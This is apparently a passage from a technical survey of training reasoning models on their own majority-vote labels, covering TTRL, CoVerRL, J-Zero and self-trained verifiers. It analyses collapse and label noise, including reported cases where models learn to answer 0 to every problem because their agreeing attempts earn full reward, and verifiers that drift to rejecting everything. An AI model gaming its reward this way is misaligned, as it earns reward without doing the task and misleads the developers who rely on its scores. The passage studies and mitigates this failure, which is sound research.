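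Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar pattern with the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B and majority votes over 32 attempts. They trained one copy of the model on each of three problem sets and tested it on other problems. With two of the sets, MATH and past AIME problems, accuracy peaked at about the same level as in training on the true answers. With DAPO, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes. At their peaks, all three models were about twice as accurate as the original, so this training is useful if it stops before accuracy falls.

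A few labeled problems can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to track accuracy. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning four settings, for voting and for four other rewards based on a model's own confidence. Nearly all of the settings eventually led to a decline. For voting, they found the following:

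| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Randomness of sampling (temperature) | Low values made the labels unstable early on; a high value delayed the decline but lowered the peak |
| Problems per update | One at a time led to collapse within 20 steps; using the whole batch of 64 at once was the most stable |
| Penalty for leaving the original model (β = 0.005) | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Attempts per vote | 32 led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass |

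Larger votes led to earlier collapse, although they identify the model's most common answer more reliably. He et al. attribute this to larger votes strengthening the majority's signal. Small votes sometimes reward different answers to the same problem at different steps, so some of their updates may cancel out.

Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning only changes when it happens. This goes slightly further than the evidence, because a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout its run and didn't collapse, though it might have in a longer run.

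The starting model made a large difference. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version already trained on worked examples improved for a while before collapsing. The larger Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because it could fit the wrong labels more easily.

In tests of seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short voting run to choose a model for that training. In their comparison, this used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They say the method needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which can't be measured without true answers. A developer who lacked them would have to rely on an indirect sign, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

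### Why locking in can't explain the collapse

Reward accuracy is the share of attempts that get the reward ground truth would have given them. Many wrong labels aren't enough on their own to push it below 1%. Suppose that of eight attempts at the restaurant problem, three give $96, two give the correct answer of $108, and three give other wrong sums. $96 wins the vote and becomes the label. The three $96 attempts are wrongly rewarded and the two $108 attempts wrongly get 0, but the other three correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 3/8. It reaches zero only if a wrong answer wins the vote and no attempt gives a different wrong answer. When the right answer wins, every attempt gets the correct reward.

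When reward accuracy falls below 1% across a training set, the majority answer must be wrong on almost every problem, including problems where it used to be right. The majorities on those problems must have changed, although the theorem assumes that majorities are stable.

### One answer for every problem

Shafayat and colleagues read the solutions their model wrote after the collapse and found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. As they point out, the reward allows this, because a model earns the full reward whenever its attempts agree. The easiest way to agree on every problem is to give the same answer to all of them.

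Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned of the same loophole. They noted that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, then saw a model do this on science questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the majority answer from 16 attempts per question, accuracy rose at first and collapsed after about 500 steps.

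They show two of the model's responses from step 846. One question asks how to make a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model correctly calculated that the sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and found the right formula for the wheel's speed, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All the attempts agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

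Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give the same answer regardless of the problem, though two examples don't prove that it answered 0 to every question. The examples show that a model can collapse without losing the ability to solve a problem. Because the vote counts only final answers, the model gets no reward for the correct working above the 0.

Such an answer could plausibly spread in the following way. On a hard problem, a model's attempts may scatter over dozens of numbers. If 0 comes up in 5% of attempts and no other number in more than 3%, 0 usually wins when the vote counts many attempts. The update then makes 0 slightly more likely on other problems too, so it wins more votes there, including some that the right answer used to win.

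This would explain why harder problems are riskier. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, and it kept improving over three passes without collapsing. It was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. They could also choose the easy problems without labels, by keeping those on which the original model's answers agreed most. This filter leaves out problems with scattered answers, where 0 can easily become the majority answer, but it keeps any problem on which the model consistently makes the same mistake.

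### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues trained models on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When the team repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

The same thing happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its attempts at nearly every problem came to agree on one answer, but its accuracy stayed high, so it must have locked in different answers to different problems. They suggest that the model soon agrees with itself on all 30 problems and then has nothing more to learn from the votes. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its attempts disagree. A habit of answering 0 earns the reward on all of them, while locking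 in the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next.

He and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. That difference is fairly modest, so distance alone probably doesn't fully explain why the first model stayed stable and the second collapsed.

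When TTRL trains a model on 30 test problems, the model probably settles on an answer to each one before it can start giving the same answer to all of them. TTRL's success there doesn't show that a model could keep learning from majority votes on 17,000 problems indefinitely.

### Which models can learn from votes

Rahman and colleagues found that success also depends on what a model learned earlier. In their main comparison, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a great deal of extra mathematical text, made lasting gains from majority voting, in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen models and Llama either failed to improve or improved briefly before getting worse.

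To test whether earlier training was the cause, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning. After that, training on majority answers improved its scores on mathematics and science tests. There were no such gains when the same mathematical text was followed by solutions without the reasoning. Since the voting method stayed the same, this is good evidence that a weak starting model is part of the problem. But the runs were fairly short, so the better preparation may have only delayed collapse.

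Another approach is to reward more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues check how strongly each intermediate step of a solution points to its own final answer rather than to the answers from other attempts. In principle, this could penalize a solution whose steps lead to 68.4 grams but whose final answer is 0. But the method needs different answers to compare, so if every attempt already ends in 0, every step counts as pointing to 0.

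### Labels from an earlier checkpoint

A model is rewarded for giving every problem the same answer only because it can change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem before training, then used the winning answers as fixed labels throughout. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with labels that changed with the model.

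Suppose the stored label is 0 for 2% of the problems. A model that always answers 0 earns the reward on only those problems, whereas it would earn the reward on every problem if the labels came from its current attempts. To earn more, it has to give different answers to different problems. However, fixed labels don't correct the original model's mistakes. If the original model's majority answer to a problem was $96, that answer is rewarded throughout training, even if the improved model's majority answer would have been $108.

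An experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict this. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates with rewards based on the majority vote among those solutions. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. But they also kept training the model on those same solutions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues kept only the labels fixed and used reinforcement learning on new solutions. Reusing old solutions may well have caused the failure, since He and colleagues found elsewhere that training became less stable when the model had changed a lot since it wrote the solutions.

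DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier before its generator, so the generator can't change the standard for its rewards simply by making its own proofs agree. This provides only some of the protection that fixed labels give, because the next verifier inherits some of what the generator has learned, possibly including its mistakes.

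## Why wrong majority labels can still improve a model

On a single problem, training on majority votes makes the model's most common answer even more common, whether it is right or wrong. But over a whole training set, it can work almost as well as training on true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects results from earlier papers. In six of these results, models voted on one set of problems and were tested on another. Majority votes recovered between 55% and 100% of the gain from training on true answers, averaging about 82%.

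The majority votes also become more accurate with training. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test problems, using majority answers as labels. A majority vote over 64 attempts was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards, so many wrong majorities must have become right, as also happened on AIME 2024.

A theoretical result makes this more puzzling. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, consider problems with two possible answers and split the share of wrong labels into two parts:

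share of wrong labels = α, give or take at most e^(−2*m*γ²)

Here α is the share of problems on which the modal answer is wrong, *m* is the number of attempts per vote, and γ is the smallest distance between the model's accuracy and 50% on any problem. With γ = 0.1, the second part is at most 0.28 for 64 attempts and 0.006 for 256. Neither more attempts nor more training problems reduce α, and the upper limit on the trained model's error includes α in full. That limit covers the worst case, in which the harm from all the wrong labels adds up, so the actual harm can be much smaller.

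### Right rewards from a wrong label

One reason is that a wrong label still gives many attempts the right reward. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the restaurant bill problem:

| Attempts | Answer | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $96 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | $108 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Seven different wrong totals | 0 | 0 |

The majority label, $96, is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37% of its majority labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Its most common answer made up 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong label. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect for a related method, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct on AIME 2024.

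These reward accuracies are less impressive than they sound. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved AIME problems in only 12.9% of its attempts, so a rule that never rewarded any answer would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything.

Of the ten attempts, two answer $96, one gives the correct answer of $108, and the other seven give scattered wrong answers. Under GRPO, the majority vote gives each $96 attempt an advantage of +2.0 and every other attempt −0.5. The true label would give the $108 attempt +3.0 and every other attempt −0.33. Both labels discourage the seven scattered answers, but the vote also discourages $108. The correct penalties on those seven answers are lucky hits, which limit the damage from a wrong label but can't explain how a wrong majority becomes right.

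### One update for many problems

Wilson and colleagues look for the explanation in how training combines the problems in a batch. For each problem, the model's attempts and their rewards determine a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to earn more reward on that problem. Training adds up the gradients from the whole batch and makes one change to the parameters, which affects the model's answers to every problem.

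A problem's own label therefore has little influence on how training changes the model's output on that problem. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. With so many other problems in a batch of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it.

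The first training batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer but at least one right attempt. The researchers estimated that the vote-based update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them. Almost all of this improvement came from the other problems in the batch, which helped about as much as they would have with true labels.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

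What matters, then, is what the errors add up to. Wilson and colleagues compare the vote-based update with the one that true labels would have produced from the same attempts:

vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × true-label update + sideways error

Shrinkage means that the model moves less far in the right direction, much as it would with a lower learning rate. The sideways error is at right angles to the true-label update, so it turns the model off course. Its length divided by the length of the true-label update is the misdirection, *R*:

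*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ² / *s*ₜ²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρₜ)

- *B* is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority label.
- *s*ₑ is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, and *s*ₜ is the typical size of one problem's true-label gradient.
- ρₑ measures how far the errors from different problems point the same way, and ρₜ does this for the true-label gradients. A value of 0 means that they have no direction in common, and 1 means that they are all parallel.

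In the formula, gradients add up like steps in a walk. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, while a hundred in one direction take the walker a hundred. True-label gradients partly share a direction, because the same good habits help on many problems. If the errors share no direction, the true signal eventually exceeds their sum as the batch gets larger, however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share one, *R* never falls below ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*ₜ) × √(ρₑ/ρₜ).

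In an invented example, half of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the true gradients, ρₜ is 0.02 and there is no shrinkage. The table gives the angle between the vote update and the true-label update:

| Problems in the batch | Errors with no common direction (ρₑ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 10,000 | 3° | 27° |

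Unrelated and aligned errors do about the same harm in a small batch. In a large batch, unrelated errors have almost no effect on the update, but aligned errors still turn it by 27 degrees.

### Measuring the errors

To find out which kind of error votes produce, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every attempt, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same attempts. For Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training, the average alignment between true-label gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. For the errors from voting, the average alignment was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a purely random reward.

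The researchers also compared the directions of whole updates. Even two updates based on true labels differ if they come from different problems, so they split each batch in half and corrected for this:

corrected cosine = *X* / √(*Y* × *Z*)

*X* is the cosine between the vote update from one half and the true-label update from the other. *Y* is the cosine between the true-label updates from the two halves, and *Z* is the cosine between the vote updates. The ratio *X* / √(*Y* × *Z*) is 1 when the two kinds of update point the same way on average, although sampling error can push the estimate above 1. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the ratio is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997, and across five Qwen and Llama models it ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. The match is less certain for the two Llama models, whose 95% intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94, which correspond to angles of about 20 degrees.

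This comparison leaves out problems on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, because true labels provide no training signal there. This excluded 92 of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base. Majority voting also provides no signal when all the attempts are right, but when they are all wrong, it still rewards the most common wrong answer. Including these problems raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, while the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985. So even these errors mostly pointed in different directions at the start of training, but they made each update considerably noisier.

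### The same error rate, with and without a pattern

The most convincing test holds the error rate constant and changes only the pattern of errors. Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule based on length. The length rule took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones.

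| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Flipping rewards at random does not change the average direction of the model's update. If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the true one, so flipping 20% of rewards makes it 60% as long. Flips that depend on response length all push the model towards shorter responses, whatever the problem. When 20% of rewards are flipped this way, the update keeps little of its original direction, and at 31% it points slightly away from it.

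The length rule is deliberately crude, and real biases can be milder. The researchers also tried an existing reward model, a model trained to score responses, which tends to give higher scores to certain kinds of response on every problem. Its corrected cosine was 0.982, slightly but measurably below 1.

### Repairs on other problems

If the updates mostly go in the right direction, the model should get better at problems it hasn't trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with the 7% that would change through sampling luck alone. Only three of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong.

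He et al. tested an extreme case by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own majority votes for only 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At a few early steps, one or two of the labels were right. After 100 steps none were, and the model's votes were increasingly concentrated on wrong answers. Its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved.

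In another of their experiments, the model trained on one problem at a time, and the attempt with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward was the model's confidence rather than a vote, and both problems had already gone from wrong to right in an earlier experiment that trained on them directly. The model was probably close to solving them.

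Results on the training problems themselves can be much worse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues followed individual problems while three models trained on them by majority vote (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They classified 0.7% of the problems as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded, meaning that the model could solve them at first but became less accurate on them. Accuracy on the degraded problems rarely recovered.

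On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems counted as degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama count must include many problems that the model still solves sometimes, just less often than before, because its accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Comparing that count directly with the 0.7% of problems learned therefore exaggerates the harm.

These results are compatible with the repairs. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on problems outside the training set, and their run was too short to complete one pass through the training problems. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on small test sets, so a wrong label could repeatedly push the model's output on the same problem in the same direction. A problem's own gradient also matters more in a small batch. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it accounted for about 30% of the change in a problem's output in a batch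 of eight problems and less than 1% in a batch of 64. A model can therefore settle on wrong answers to its training problems while improving on others, as happened with the 32 problems that He and colleagues chose.

### Where true labels stay ahead

Majority labels can match the direction of each update that true labels would give and still produce a worse model. Wilson and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on true labels, with the same problems in the same order, and compared the two models on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on true labels raised it to 0.845. For single attempts, training on votes achieved about 90% of the gain from true labels, but for the majority answer only about a quarter. So most of the gain from training on votes was sharpening, and true labels were much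 better at correcting wrong majority answers.

Part of the gain in single attempts may come from learning to give a readable final answer rather than from better mathematics. During the first eight steps of the true-label run, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84%. Training on majority votes also rewards readable answers, so both kinds of training teach this habit on every problem. The habit helps single attempts more than it helps a majority vote, which already ignores unreadable answers. Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, and the training runs used only a single Qwen model.

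The errors also build up slightly over time. From step 3 to step 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label updates. Their sum grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, compared with about 0.540 for a random walk of the same steps and 0.762 for the true-label updates.

Over those nine steps the true signal grew faster than the error, so the measurements don't predict a collapse. But a small common direction in the errors matters more the longer training continues. By the arithmetic used for batches, an overlap of 0.030 would make up most of the accumulated error after roughly 35 steps. The run lasted 26 steps, less than a quarter of one pass through its 29,000 problems. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four passes through a different set.

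The theory would predict collapse if the errors became aligned. A model that starts to answer 0 to every problem makes the same mistake everywhere, so the wrong labels all push it in one direction and a larger batch can't cancel them. The scatter in the errors that Wilson and colleagues measured is therefore a property of the model early in training, and training on votes can remove it.

### Current labels or fixed ones

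Wilson and colleagues argue for using labels from the current model rather than from the original model, as it was before training. At step 20, they relabelled the current model's attempts with the original model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, almost as many as the current model's 35%. But the resulting update went only 63% as far in the true-label direction, compared with 98% for current labels, and its angle from that direction was about 25 degrees instead of 14.

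Zuo and colleagues give another reason to use current labels. As the model improves, its votes improve, so it can learn from better labels than it started with. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from the AMC, another American competition, single attempts and 16-attempt votes both became more accurate. By the end, the accuracy of single attempts was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the original model's votes.

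In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, however, fixed labels kept training stable and led to about the same accuracy as current ones. This is better evidence about long training because it compares whole runs, while the case for current labels is based on the quality of one update at step 20. Most of the difference in that update was shrinkage, which Wilson and colleagues themselves liken to a lower learning rate. A developer could partly make up for shrinkage by training for longer, but it is harder to recover from a collapse.

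Current labels therefore seem the better choice for a short run on varied problems, especially if the developer can use a few true answers to decide when to stop. Fixed labels are safer for a long run that nobody can check.

### Scattered errors and shared misconceptions

Wrong labels do little harm to the direction of training if each batch contains many different problems and the errors differ from one problem to the next. Suppose a model leaves out the appetizer in one problem, misreads a date in another and drops a minus sign in a third. These errors have little in common, and the rest of the batch outweighs them. But if the model always calculates the tip on the entrees alone, every restaurant problem pushes training in the same wrong direction, and adding more of these problems strengthens the error along with the useful signal.

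A developer can't use the error rate to tell these cases apart. In the experiment with flipped rewards, about 20% of the rewards were wrong under both methods, but one method left the direction of the update intact and the other almost destroyed it. Measuring alignment directly requires true labels, because the error is the difference between the vote update and the true-label update. Without them, a developer can only look for signs of a pattern, such as the same answer winning the vote on many unrelated problems.

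These experiments all used problems with short final answers. If the same principle holds for proofs, a verifier that occasionally misjudges unrelated proofs would do little damage to its generator, but one that always accepts a particular kind of gap would train the generator to leave such gaps.

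## Training the verifier without ground truth

A verifier can keep a generator's repeated errors out of the training labels only if it recognizes them. This is hard when one model plays both roles and no true answers are available, because the verifier must learn from labels based on the generator's own votes. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoVerRL* whether a verifier trained this way can still learn to reject some wrong labels.

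### A vote with a veto

CoVerRL, published in March 2026, adds a verifier to the kind of majority-vote training used in TTRL. For each problem, a training step works like this:

1. The generator makes 32 attempts, and the most frequent answer becomes a draft label.
2. The verifier reads up to eight of the attempts that reached this answer. It checks each one in writing and calls it correct or wrong.
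3. If more than half of these verdicts are "correct", the label stands. Otherwise the verifier has vetoed it, and the problem drops out of this step.
4. The verifier also checks an attempt that reached the rarest answer, as many times as it checked the majority's attempts.
5. After each verdict of "wrong", the generator writes six revisions of the rejected attempt.
6. The generator earns a reward for every attempt or revision that gives the majority answer. The verifier earns one for calling the majority's attempts correct and the rare one wrong. A GRPO update then trains the model in both roles.

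Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at the restaurant bill problem leave out the appetizer and give $96, nine give the correct $108, and the rest give other totals. The draft label is then $96. If at least four of the eight checks flag the missing appetizer, the problem is discarded. This avoids training on the wrong label, but the label doesn't change to $108, so the model learns nothing from its nine correct attempts. If only three checks flag the error, $96 remains the label. Those three correct verdicts count as mistakes, and a revision earns the reward only if it returns to $96.

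### How much the veto helps

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training problems. Under plain voting, label accuracy stayed at around 70%, and reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%. Under CoVerRL, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%.

The two label accuracies probably cover different sets of problems, because CoVerRL's leaves out the ones that the verifier vetoed. The verifier's true-negative rate rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while its true-positive rate stayed at about 95%. If the majority is right on 70% of problems, a veto with those rates gives

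label accuracy at the start = 0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.78) = 74%

label accuracy at the end = 0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 82%

The first result is close to the reported 75%. To reach the final 88%, the majority would have to be right on about 79% of problems before any veto, so the generator's votes probably improved too. This estimate is rough because the rates may describe single solutions rather than whole problems. Either way, the trained verifier still missed about half of the errors.

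CoVerRL beat plain voting by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points across three models on three mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science. Those gains are for answers the model had checked and revised. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points.

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Averaging their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base over the four tests gives:

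| Version | First attempt | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Plain voting, dropping problems where the majority has under 20% of votes | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| CoVerRL without the veto | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL with plain voting's limit on updates | 34.4% | 34.7% |

Training the verifier matters most in CoVerRL, which is hardly better than plain voting without it. The veto itself adds about two points, and much of the remaining gain comes from practice at checking and revising.

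The last row shows that the methods also differ in how far each update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, which is unrelated to verification. CoVerRL had a looser limit than plain voting. With the same limit for both, its advantage shrinks to 1.3 points on first attempts and 1.7 after self-correction. Pan and colleagues had good reason to give plain voting the tighter limit, since it collapsed under the looser one. The verifier may therefore help partly by letting training use the looser limit without collapsing.

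The much simpler remedy of dropping problems with a small majority achieved more than half of CoVerRL's gain on first attempts. But its effect on label accuracy faded during training. As the model's answers became more alike, almost every majority, including the wrong ones, passed the 20% threshold.

The reported improvement in checking may partly reflect better solutions. Qwen2.5-7B judged its own MATH-500 solutions correctly 54.0% of the time before training and 86.5% afterwards, but a verifier that accepted everything would also have improved, from about 50% to 77%, because more of the solutions were correct. On AIME 2024, the trained model judged 58.8% of its solutions correctly, while rejecting all of them would have scored about 85%. The mathematics part of RewardBench provides better evidence because its solutions come from other sources. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 58.6% to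 70.0% on that benchmark, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 67.3%.

### What a verifier can learn from votes

A verifier can correct the majority votes it was trained on because it reads the reasoning in each solution, while the vote counts only final answers. Some faults look similar in the reasoning across problems, so the verifier can learn to recognize them on problems where the vote is right and then detect them on problems where it is wrong.

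Suppose the verifier checks 100 solutions with majority answers and 100 with rare answers, and a dropped minus sign appears in 5 of the first group and 30 of the second. The verdict "wrong" earns the reward for 30 of these 35 solutions. The verifier therefore learns to reject solutions that drop a minus sign, even on a problem where most attempts do so.

Suppose the generator habitually calculates a tip on the entrees alone, and this fault appears in 30 solutions that reach the majority answer and 5 that reach a rare one. The verifier is rewarded for the verdict "correct" in 30 of these 35 cases, so it learns to accept the fault. Training on votes can therefore teach a verifier to reject a fault only if the fault is more common among rare answers than among majority answers. An error that produces the majority answer on a few problems can still meet that condition, but one that does so wherever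 it occurs can't.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a verifier noticed that a solution's final answer didn't match its working, but missed a sign error. The problem asks for the angle between two lines, one of them given by 6*x* = −*y* = −4*z*, and the correct answer is 90°. The generator set all three expressions equal to *t* and wrote *z* = *t*/4 instead of *z* = −*t*/4. This led to a cosine of −0.41, or an angle of about 114°, but the generator then answered 120°. The verifier rejected the solution because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. It had made the same sign error in its own working, however, so it would probably have accepted an answer of 114°.

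The verifier also has to keep writing out its reasoning. When Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its checks shrank from more than 500 tokens to little more than a verdict within 100 steps, and became less accurate.

The verifier can also learn to give the same verdict every time. Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier method that didn't balance majority and rare examples. The verifier ended up rejecting nearly everything, and the model's accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. CoVerRL avoids this by using equal numbers of each, but it also uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the balance may not fully explain the improvement.

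Pan and colleagues calculate how strongly each group of verdicts affects training. If the verifier calls a share *p* of the group correct, GRPO gives the group a weight proportional to

√(*p* × (1 − *p*))

If a verifier accepts 95% of majority solutions and 60% of rare ones, their weights are 0.22 and 0.49, so training concentrates on the verifier's weaker skill, rejecting rare answers. But the weight is zero when every verdict in a group is the same, so if the verifier always accepts a repeated error, those checks produce no training signal. Once all 32 attempts agree, there is no rare answer left to compare with the majority, so the method has to catch an error before then.

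### Ordering answers by how the model made them

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid votes altogether. In their system, a Challenger invents tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger earns more when the Solver's answers score badly, and the Solver earns more when they score well. The Judge trains on pairs of answers, and the way the system produced each answer determines which one counts as better:

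- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer the tasks.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's answer in one go.

For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(*J*(better answer) − *J*(worse answer))

where *J* is the Judge's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the Judge scores the supposedly better answer much higher.

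These orderings don't depend on the Judge's opinion, so a biased Judge can't simply reinforce its own bias, but the orderings can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. It chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It chose the assembled answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration and in fewer than half until the fourth, so by Claude's judgment, most of these pairs trained the Judge on the wrong order for three iterations. The figure later reached 70–80%.

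Training the Judge helped in the long run. With Qwen3-4B-Base as Challenger and Solver and a trained Judge, the average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4 over ten iterations. With a frozen Judge, the average rose at a similar rate for about three iterations, then levelled off and ended at 52.7. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the average rose from 9.6 to 20.8 with a trained Judge and to 16.4 with a frozen one.

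Most of the gain was therefore available without retraining the Judge. Chu and colleagues describe the system as starting from "zero data", but the Judge began as an existing reward model, already trained on a large collection of preferences between answers. J-Zero shows that a loop can extend a good judge's usefulness, but not that a loop can create a good judge.

### Learning from a reference solution

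Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train the verifier using reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution on its own can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. They therefore run the same model with two prompts. The "teacher" prompt includes the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, and the "student" prompt leaves out the reference solution. Training brings the student's written feedback closer to the teacher's, and a second reward encourages verdicts that match the true answer. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

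In a test of the verifier, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds. On hard competition problems that the model had originally solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that it had never solved in the original attempts, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with an untrained one.

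Training the verifier only to predict whether the answer was right helped much less. It barely improved the revisions, probably because a generator needs feedback that locates its mistake. Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's idea of rewarding the verifier for feedback that a meta-verifier approves, and saw little effect. This is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's method, because they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier. They had no access to DeepSeek's, which was trained on experts' grades.

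In a further experiment, they trained the generator while a verifier commented on its attempts. In one version, which used no reference solutions, the generator gave itself feedback. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained verifier. The paper lists this version under "Not using oracle solutions", but the generator was still rewarded for matching the true final answer, so the result doesn't show what a cycle would achieve without any ground truth.

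A developer without reference solutions could show the teacher a solution from the majority instead. That would bring the circularity back, because when the majority is wrong, the teacher would report the differences between a correct attempt and the wrong "reference" as faults.

### Comparing self-made labels with true ones

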